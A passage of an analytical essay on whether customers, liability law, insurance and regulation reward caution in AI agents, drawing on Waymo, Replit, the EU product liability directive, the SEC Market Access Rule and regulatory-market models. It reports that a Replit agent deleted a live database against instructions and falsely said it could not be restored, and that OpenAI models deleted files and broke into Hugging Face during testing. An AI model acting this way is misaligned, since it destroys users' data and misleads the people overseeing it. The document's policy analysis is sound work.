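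Waymo calculates that over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (about 185 instead of about 1,025), and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were down by 93%, so people who never paid for a ride benefited too.

These are the company's own comparisons, but insurance claims support them. A December 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles. It found two claims for bodily injury and nine for property damage, compared with about 26 and 78 expected from human drivers. Waymo's researchers helped write the study, and two injury claims are a small number. However, insurers settle claims for their own reasons, and Swiss Re based its human baseline on more than 500,000 claims.

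Riders have also paid extra for driverless cars. The price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco in spring 2025 cost $20.43, about 31% more than the $15.58 average for Uber. However, some riders may have been paying for novelty or for a car without a stranger in it.

### What a safety pause did to Waymo's rides

Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much business a company loses when it limits its agents. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from the state's regulator to report that rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August. After freeway service began to return at the end of July, rides rose to about 357,000 a week in September, a state record and about 50% more than a year earlier.

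If the pause caused the entire drop from April's peak, Waymo lost about 375,000 rides to it in July and August, roughly a week's worth at September's rate. Other things may have contributed to the weak summer. The recovery suggests that riders either waited or came back, whereas the argument from competition implies a permanent loss of market share.

Waymo also spends money on caution that riders barely see. Its remote staff helped cars about four times per hundred rides that quarter, and nearly 48% of the miles its cars drove in California had no rider aboard, though much of that empty driving probably has nothing to do with caution. Collisions, including minor ones, fell to 6.0 per million miles from about 10 in the previous quarter. An owner less rich than Alphabet might have given up some of these safeguards long before the service made money.

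### Caution or better technology

Waymo was more cautious than Cruise, but it also had a head start. It began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and had more time to develop its driving software. Better software makes a robotaxi service both safer and easier to expand, so the company with the better software might have won whether or not it was cautious. Caution may have helped indirectly by keeping Waymo in business while its technology improved, but we can't tell how much from two companies that differ in so many other ways.

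Caution also doesn't prevent every failure. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how, as the service expands, Waymo's cars keep encountering situations for which they have no scripted response. A limit that works in one city may need to be redesigned for another.

Tesla took a different course, selling driver-assistance software to the public while human drivers remained responsible for watching the road. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars after the federal safety regulator found that its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Its deliveries in 2024 were only about 1% lower than the year before, though prices, new models and competition also affect car sales.

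Tesla behaved more like Waymo when it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025. It invited a small group of customers, kept to part of the city and put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began removing the employee from some rides. Even a company known for boldness accepted tight limits once it could no longer rely on customers to take the wheel. Buyers may therefore have tolerated Autopilot less because they liked risk than because they were confident they could take over in time.

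### After software agents' accidents

Companies that sell software agents have so far suffered little visible commercial damage from their agents' accidents. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly.

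Less than two months later, Replit announced that it had raised $250 million at a $3 billion valuation, and that its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in under a year. Most of this growth probably came before the accident, and Lemkin got his data back. Replit might also have grown faster without the bad publicity. But any loss of trust was too small to stop investors from backing it. OpenAI likewise had more demand than it could serve in the summer of 2026, when its models' file deletions and escapes made news.

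Both sellers responded to the accidents. Replit began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones, and OpenAI's later model Astra was less likely than Sol to destroy data. Customers can therefore get a limit added by complaining, without switching sellers. Complaints work for damage that customers notice and can describe, and they lead more readily to specific protections than to a general penalty on impact.

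### What organizations say about agents

Surveys show plenty of distrust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Of those asked about agents, 87% were concerned about accuracy and 81% about the security and privacy of data. But 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, so distrust often goes together with use. (Agents have improved greatly since then, and attitudes may have changed too.)

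The research firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software in 2025 and found that only 15% were considering, testing or using agents that work without human oversight. Even if the rest want restraint, they may not reward sellers of cautious agents, because an organization can buy the most capable agent available and restrict it by withholding passwords or requiring approval for payments. The organization then controls how strict the limits are and can relax them later.

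People also tend to act less cautiously than their answers suggest. Anthropic's users approved almost every permission prompt, and its hired testers approved most of the dangerous ones. Someone who says they worry about an agent's mistakes may still choose the agent that interrupts less.

### Anthropic's customers after the Pentagon dispute

When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on military use, customers had an unusual chance to reward restraint that mainly protected other people, and many individuals did. At the end of February, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, just after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

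This is evidence against a strict reading of the share-price studies, since most of these users were in no danger from autonomous weapons. But they gave up very little, because downloading a free app takes a minute and Anthropic's terms for the military didn't make Claude any worse at their own tasks. They would give up more if an impact penalty slowed the product down.

But the government's response gave some businesses a reason to avoid Claude. Companies with military contracts had to consider whether they could keep using it, and Anthropic told a court that the designation was making customers hesitate. There was no sign of a mass departure in Anthropic's reported annualized revenue, which rose from about $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in April. But demand for its coding agents was already growing very fast, so the increase can't show how many customers Anthropic gained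 or lost because of the dispute.

### The investment case for safety products

Some people in AI safety think the rewards for caution can be self-reinforcing. Like Beren Millidge, they think buyers will pay for reliability, so work that makes agents more reliable and easier to observe and control has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it makes the agents more commercially competitive. They expect companies that sell such work to attract money and staff, the staff to learn more about safety, and the industry to gradually favor systems that people can understand and govern.

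The argument is convincing for products like Claude Code's automatic check, which spares users interruptions. It is weaker for any part of an impact penalty that buyers don't value, such as a limit on how much money or computing power the agent gains for them. Investment may then go to safety work in general while such limits stay neglected.

Tools that make agents safer can also encourage buyers to take more risk. Suppose a monitoring tool halves the number of accidents per task, and the buyer then feels safe enough to give agents three times as many tasks. Total accidents rise by half. The buyer may accept this because the extra work is worth more than the extra repairs cost. But people outside the firm are exposed to the extra accidents and don't benefit from the extra work. The firm's reliance on agents also triples, and accident records would not measure that.

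## Whether liability and insurance make caution pay

People who don't buy from a firm can still sue it when its agents damage something. If the damages are high enough, an operator loses money by dropping an impact penalty, and the alignment tax becomes negative even if no customer prefers cautious agents. Liability has this effect only if victims can win in court and the operator can pay what it owes.

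### When damages exceed the gain

Suppose an operator could earn an extra $200,000 a year by dropping a limit on its agents, but doing so would add a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The added expected harm would be $500,000 a year. An operator that had to pay for all the harm it caused would lose an average of $300,000 a year by dropping the limit, so it would keep the limit.

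An operator with only $10 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it causes. It expects to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, so it comes out $100,000 ahead by dropping the limit.

Let *g* be the yearly gain from dropping the limit, *p* the added chance of an accident, *H* the harm, *A* the most the operator can lose, and *q* the chance that the victims win. The operator keeps the limit when

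*p · q · min(H, A) > g*

where min(*H, A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If victims always win, the operator keeps the limit only if it has more than $20 million to lose. If they win less than 40% of the time, even the richest operator drops it.

In a competitive market, this favors operators with few assets. The small operator gains $100,000 a year from its unconstrained agents, while a rich rival can't profit from doing the same. The rich firm might try to run its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

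### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay the damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. They also have less reason to buy insurance. For the operator with $10 million, a fair premium for full coverage would be $500,000, but without insurance it expects to lose only $100,000 of its own money. The other $400,000 would cover harm it would never have paid for.

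A government could make the insurance compulsory. If the insurer can tell whether the limit is on, it charges $500,000 more when the limit is off, and the operator keeps the limit. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and the operator drops the limit. Shavell proved that when insurers can't observe care, people with compulsory full coverage take no care, although most would have taken some without insurance.

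| Operator | Expected yearly cost of dropping the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million to lose, uninsured | $500,000 | Keep |
| $30 million to lose, uninsured | $300,000 | Keep |
| $10 million to lose, uninsured | $100,000 | Drop |
| Fully insured, insurer can see the limit | $500,000 | Keep |
| Fully insured, insurer can't see the limit | $0 | Drop |

Compulsory insurance could therefore make the operator with $30 million less careful. Insurers often handle this problem by making customers pay the first part of any loss. In this example that part would have to exceed $20 million, which the small operator doesn't have.

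Shavell expected that insurers could check safety devices more easily than behavior, such as how well a firm trains its staff. An impact penalty that the developer trained into a model resembles a device, while an impact allowance *R* that the operator can change at any time is closer to behavior.

These figures are for strict liability, under which an operator pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, which can give an operator with few assets a stronger incentive to be careful. Suppose the yearly chance of the accident is 1.5% with the limit and 2.5% without it. Under strict liability, dropping the limit raises the small operator's expected payment by $100,000, from $150,000 to $250,000. It gains $200,000 by dropping the limit, so it does. Under negligence, if courts regard the limit as reasonable care, the operator pays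 nothing while it keeps the limit and expects to pay $250,000 if it drops it. It keeps the limit because that expected payment is more than the $200,000 gain.

But competition could weaken the negligence rule. If most operators have dropped their limits, each can argue that it followed common practice. American judges don't have to accept that argument. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs.

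Governments could also require operators to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may keep out people who have few assets but ought to take part. A $50 million minimum, for example, would exclude the small operator even if it kept its limit and caused almost no harm. He also suggests extending liability to someone richer who can control the person causing the harm. Developers fit this description because they have far more money than most operators and can refuse to let them raise *R*.

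### Strict liability and punitive damages for AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to apply these tools to advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He prefers strict liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which are already subject to strict liability.

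Weil proposes punitive damages to address disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care if it gets bigger. Weil would therefore make the company pay for the risk of such a disaster earlier, when the same danger causes a smaller accident. The goal, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

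Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, for an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a 1% chance each year of a much smaller accident from the same flaw. If the court adds $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay the missing $10 million a year.

But the developer might prevent the smaller accident without making the disaster any less likely, for instance by blocking the action that caused the last lawsuit without fixing the flaw behind it. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a real danger. He wanted the size of the award to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller accident reduces the risk of disaster.

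Punitive damages also require defendants who are insured or rich, because a company with $10 million cannot pay a $1 billion award. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. An announcement of his February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026) describes a version in which the required coverage rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

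Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, a smaller role, expecting it mostly to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers creating risks for other people.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that if a company's progress leads its rivals to move faster and take less care, courts could not fairly or practically hold that company responsible for the harm its rivals then cause. This limit matters for the argument from competition because an operator that drops its impact penalty would likewise pay only for the harm its own agents cause, even if it pushes every competitor to drop theirs.

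### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies strict liability to software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Every EU country must put the rules into its own law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Victims generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so those in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for national laws before they can use the new rules.

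A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume a defect once the victim shows that one is likely. Several provisions seem to fit agents well:

- A developer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this causes.
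- It can't escape by listing every possible side effect in a warning.
- It can't exclude its liability in a contract, and national law can't cap the amount.
- If it loosens an agent's limits through an update and this makes the agent unsafe, it can't object that the agent was safe when sold.

Under these rules, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original developer's control and puts it back on the market or into service is also liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to a company that retrains an open-weight model to remove an impact penalty and sells the result. It probably doesn't apply to an operator who raises *R* within a range the developer offers, because the developer has foreseen that change.

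Two provisions weaken the incentive to be cautious. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer can't lose a case just because its rival sells a more careful agent. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use purely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work at all. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim if it can't recover them for free. A company that loses its customer database has no claim under these rules, and neither does anyone who has lost only money.

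A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some of these cases by making it easier for victims, including businesses, to prove that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while center-right members answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was enough.

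Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that liability for harm during testing is also in dispute. When OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company and the models were not yet on the market. Either fact would probably have kept the new product rules from applying.

### Lawsuits in the United States

Americans harmed by AI mostly rely on general rules about negligence, defective products and deception, and courts are still working out how these apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead after her teenage son's suicide. The company later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the case.

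The largest new cases come from states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Most examples involve chatbots that encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. But the suits also cite agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

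States can win sums that matter even to a very large developer. Eight states sued OpenAI after Meta settled claims over children's safety for $18 billion (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

However, these suits mainly allege deception, so they give developers as much reason to advertise accurately as to be cautious. A developer that promises a strict impact penalty and then raises *R* without disclosing it could face such a suit, but one that never mentions a penalty is harder to accuse of deception.

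### Whether the developer or the operator pays

An AI agent can't pay damages. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada paid as the operator, but many operators don't build the models they use.

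Europe's new rules put more of the liability on sellers. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if someone else developed it. An injured person can also claim from the maker of a faulty component, and each company is liable for the whole amount.

Contracts often leave the user to pay for financial losses. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, ActuIA reports. Developers' standard contracts with businesses usually cap what the developer owes. American courts often refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses, on the view that businesses should settle by contract who bears them. So the developer, which can build an impact penalty into the model, often pays little for an operator's accident, and a small operator may be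 unable to pay much.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Many ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor rule it out, but this is changing. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes, and that most customers haven't checked. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She has a commercial interest in saying so, because her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, but the trade press describes the same trend.

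Policies that don't mention AI agents can also lead to disputes. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents raise new questions for cyber insurers, which have spent years defining what counts as a hack. For example, an agent that deletes files using a password its operator gave it hasn't broken into anything, so the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about whether the policy covers the loss.

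Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI agents, since many customers run the same model. If a faulty update makes the agents of 1,000 customers delete data on the same day, the insurer faces 1,000 claims at once. Car insurers don't have this problem with ordinary drivers, whose accidents are mostly unrelated.

In Shavell's model, exclusions don't always reduce caution. An operator with $30 million that loses its coverage has a reason to keep its limit because its own money is at risk again, but an operator with $10 million still drops its limit. Neither would respond to an exclusion it didn't know about, and Lucas and Kenneally suggest that most companies don't know they have lost coverage.

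In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers claims when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. This rewards consistency more than caution, because an agent that was reckless from the start may never get worse.

The start-up Harbor comes closer to making insurance depend on an agent's limits. It raised $10 million in October 2026 and plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions in advance and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The insurer would run the limit itself, so it could observe how much care an operator takes, and the operator could not secretly loosen the limit. But Harbor is new and small, and public information doesn't show how much any insurer reduces its premiums for a stricter limit.

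Insurers could also learn which agents are dangerous much sooner than their customers can, because they see the accidents of many operators. They could then charge more to cover more destructive agents, which would give even operators who had never had an accident a reason to choose safer ones.

### A deleted database and a sector without checkers

A court can't order compensation, and an insurer can't calculate a premium, without a victim, a cause and a sum of money. Liability therefore rewards operators for avoiding attributable harm, which is damage that someone can trace to one agent and one victim.

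Suppose a bookkeeping firm's agent deletes a client's database. The agent's log records the deletion command, and restoring the data costs $400,000. A liability cap in the client's contract may prevent it from recovering the full amount, but the firm still has a reason to limit its agents, and an insurer can estimate how much those limits are worth. If the agent deletes the firm's own data, the firm bears the loss without any lawsuit.

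Suppose 200 auditing firms hand their work to agents over ten years. Their clients ask for lower fees, every contract is lawful, and the agents make fewer mistakes than people did. The firms stop training junior auditors, and by the end nobody in the sector can tell whether the agents' work is right. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task, which makes the takeover more likely.

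It is hard to say who could sue. The clients got what they asked for at a lower price, and people who might have become auditors chose other careers. No single firm caused the loss, since the skill would have disappeared even if any one firm had acted differently. Nobody knows what a society's ability to check its own accounts is worth in dollars. If an impact penalty made agents turn down some of this work, their operator would lose fees and save nothing in damages.

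Courts have relaxed some of these requirements before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't prove which of its many manufacturers had made the pills, so California's supreme court let them claim from each company according to its market share. A judge could divide responsibility among 200 auditing firms in the same way. But the women had physical injuries and the drug was harmful, whereas the auditing firms supplied good work that their clients wanted.

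State attorneys general can generally seek penalties under state consumer laws without showing what each person lost. In their suits against OpenAI, they mention harm to people's critical thinking, which is the closest any of these cases comes to gradual disempowerment. But their main charge is that OpenAI misled its customers, a charge that would not apply to the auditing firms because they misled nobody.

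Liability might also protect human influence indirectly. Victims can sue over agents' errors that nobody catches, so a firm has a reason to keep people who can catch them. Suppose a team of checkers costs $1 million a year and catches ten errors that would each have led to $200,000 in damages. The firm keeps the team because it prevents $2 million in damages. Once better agents make only one such error a year, the firm dismisses the team because it costs more than the $200,000 in damages it prevents.

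Liability thus stops protecting the checkers' jobs just when the agents become good enough to replace them. It could even speed up their replacement. If agents are clearly more accurate than people, a firm that lets an employee overrule an agent may look careless in court when the employee is wrong.

### Duties that need no victim

A legislature can create a duty even where there is no victim to sue in tort. American pilots, for example, must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. A pilot who breaks this rule has done something wrong even if the flight lands safely. A law could likewise require every auditing firm to employ people who regularly check accounts without an agent's help.

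The EU already has duties of this general kind, which apply before anyone has suffered harm. Its AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in eight high-risk categories, although the EU has postponed the deadline to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide who within the company is responsible for managing large-scale risks and give those people enough staff, money and computing power (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

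Mandatory safety requirements can also make lawsuits easier. Under the new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks such a requirement. But this helps only someone who has suffered an injury that the rules cover.

Neither European duty would necessarily protect the auditors. A company can assign a person to oversee each of its agents while the sector as a whole loses the skill needed for meaningful oversight. To prevent this, legislators would have to decide in advance which human abilities to preserve and how much of each is enough, whereas a court can wait for an accident and measure the damage.

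The penalty for breaking such a law would also have to exceed what a firm saves. If a firm saves $1 million a year by dismissing its checkers, and inspectors have a one in five chance of noticing each year, the fine has to be more than $5 million. A firm with less than that to lose would still dismiss them, unless the regulator could also take away its license.

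## Whether regulation can hold all competitors to the same limits

A law that holds operators to the same limit removes the advantage of dropping it, but only among the operators the law covers. In the customer-records example, an operator with the impact allowance *R* at 1 gets a utility of 6, while a rival with *R* at 10 gets 9. If the law holds both to 1, each gets 6 and neither has an advantage. Their customers still go without the other 3 units, so the alignment tax remains, but it no longer determines which operators grow.

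### What a binding rule needs

In the game between two firms, a large enough sanction kept both careful. A real law also has to meet some conditions that the game took for granted:

- The law requires something that inspectors can measure.
- Inspectors have a reasonable chance of detecting violations.
- The sanction, multiplied by that chance, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.
- The rule covers the rivals that operators worry about.

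Gaps in a law's coverage may do less damage than they seem to. Competition removes penalties fastest when operators copy their rivals or loosen their own limits, and the law forbids covered operators from doing either. A rival the law doesn't cover can then gain only by taking customers, which is slow. Suppose the law covers 80% of a market, and covered operators grow by 8% a quarter while the rest grow by 10%. The two groups reach equal size after about 76 quarters, or 19 years. If covered operators grow by only 5%, it takes seven and a half years, and if they don't grow at all, it takes less than four. Lawmakers would usually have time to extend the law to the remaining operators, unless covered operators moved abroad or persuaded lawmakers to weaken it.

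### Risk checks on American stock exchanges

The United States has had a rule of this kind for fast computer trading since 2011. Stock exchanges accept orders only from approved firms, mostly brokers. By 2009 many brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity. Traders called it "naked" access when nobody checked these orders before they reached the exchange. Checks delay orders, and some trading systems responded in under a thousandth of a second.

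The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these markets. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in American shares, though one broker told the SEC the figure could be as low as 10%. The SEC worried about faulty programs. A program that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

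The SEC also gave a reason that closely matches the argument from competition. Some brokers had so far refused to offer naked access because they considered it too risky. Without a rule, the SEC wrote, they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway.

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) ended naked access by requiring about 1,375 brokers to check every order before it went out. Their systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose size, price or repetition suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurances. Its chief executive must certify them every year.

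The SEC estimated that compliance would cost the industry about $113 million a year, or roughly $82,000 per broker. Others expected far higher costs, and one commenter estimated that building suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. Small firms objected that they would lose the speed that let them compete with larger ones. The SEC conceded that the rule might drive some of them to merge or leave, but decided that protecting the whole market justified this.

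Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, studied what happened when the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, but trading became cheaper for other investors. Firms that post prices at which anyone can buy or sell had been losing money to traders who reacted to news before the firms could update their prices. Once this happened less often, the firms could offer better prices. So at least some of the advantage the rule removed had come at other traders' expense. If unconstrained agents also gain partly by beating one another to scarce resources such as computing power, the economy would lose less from a common limit than a single operator would lose by adopting that limit alone.

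### Knight Capital

The rule did not prevent an accident of the kind the SEC had feared. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began using faulty code in the program that sent its orders. The SEC (2013) found that the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

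Knight had some controls, but none of them compared the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it. The firm had also not linked the account that received the unwanted shares to its automatic limits on total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering how the program might fail.

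Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the SEC's first under the rule. The accident had cost almost 40 times as much. Knight lacked effective limits even though it had a legal duty and a strong financial reason to keep them.

Brokers paid about $80 million in fines over the rule's first ten years, according to Law360's *10 Years On SEC's Market Access Rule* (2021). That averages about $5,800 a year for each of 1,375 brokers, far less than the $82,000 the SEC expected each to spend on compliance. A violator would expect to pay more than this average, since most brokers presumably complied. Brokers probably also had other reasons to comply, including the risk of losing money or their permission to trade. Some still don't set reasonable limits on orders, according to *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers.

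### Where the comparison with trading fails

The SEC could write this rule because a stock order has a price and a size, which a computer can compare with a dollar limit. Nobody has an equally clear unit for an AI agent's impact. Orders also have to pass through an exchange, where the SEC can trace each one to a broker, but an operator can run an agent on its own computers without telling anyone.

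A trading check delays an order slightly but lets almost every legitimate order through, whereas an impact penalty may rule out the plan an operator wants, which gives the operator more reason to evade the rule. Brokers also have their own reason to prevent mistaken orders, which hurt the firm that sends them, as Knight's did. Operators have no such reason to limit diffuse harm. The Market Access Rule is therefore a good precedent for requiring sandboxes or checks before irreversible actions, but a poor one for limiting how much money, computing power or influence agents gather for their operators.

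### How to pay private inspectors

A government may not employ enough people who can judge the newest AI models. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, the government would set safety targets, license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models whether such regulators would keep companies careful.

In the model, companies race in pairs for a prize. A reckless company moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *r* of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. Ignoring the small direct cost of safety work, a world of reckless companies produces *s*(1 − *r*) times as much value as a world of careful ones. Society is therefore better off with careful companies when *s*(1 − *r*) is below 1.

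Recklessness also lets a company take the prize from its rival. Suppose rivals are equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful company wins half its races against careful rivals and none against reckless ones, or a quarter overall, while a reckless company finishes first in three quarters of its races. Companies therefore learn to be careful without regulation only when 3*s*(1 − *r*) is below 1, where *s* is the speed of reckless companies relative to careful ones and *r* is the risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the range of risks where society wants care but competition produces recklessness. If reckless companies are 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from about 33% to 78%. Counting harm to people outside the race would extend it to lower risks.

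Private regulators can pay for thorough tests, which catch 60% of reckless companies in the main example, or save the money and catch none. Companies can see how thorough their regulator is, and may learn to be careful only when the tests are thorough. The table shows what a regulator then earns per company if thorough testing costs 1 and the government's payment is 1.2.

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
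|---|---|---|
| The same fee to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for catching a reckless company | −1 | 0 |
| A fee, withdrawn if the regulator misses a reckless company | 0.2 | 0 |

The government pays the bounty only when a regulator catches a violation, so a regulator thorough enough to deter violations earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing in tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues recommend the fee that the government can withdraw, which also rewards a regulator when its companies behave well.

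Under this scheme, if companies are reckless whatever the regulator does, a thorough regulator misses so many violations that it loses money unless the fee is above about 2.8. A fee that high would encourage regulators to slow companies down even where the risk is low.

Bova and colleagues also modeled a government that inspects companies itself and is as good as private regulators at catching reckless ones. It deterred all recklessness in the dilemma zone, but it also slowed companies down where society would have preferred speed. Private regulators mostly gave up in those cases, which the researchers consider an advantage of private regulation. They add that overregulation matters less when AI causes large harm to outsiders, so direct government inspection may be better in such cases.

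The government also has to discover what private regulators have missed, or it can't know when to withdraw a fee. People may notice a deleted database without an inspection, but an agent that slowly gathers influence for its operator may never cause an incident that reveals a regulator was lax.

### What AI laws require so far

The Framework Newsletter (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. They must document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The duties for high-risk uses, including human oversight, have been postponed until December 2027. In the April 2026 negotiations over the postponement, the proposed date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules was August 2, 2028.

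In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI. These laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not passed a comparable law, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

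| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Binding standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later, in mid-2028. The White House has meanwhile given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

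The life-cycle safety standards that China announced in November could cover how operators use agents as well as how developers train them. But they will matter little to foreign competitors until China writes detailed rules and enforces them.

None of the Western laws and bills caps how much an agent may change the world while doing a permitted task. For the most advanced models, they mainly require tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A model could pass these tests and still delete files that its user wanted to keep.

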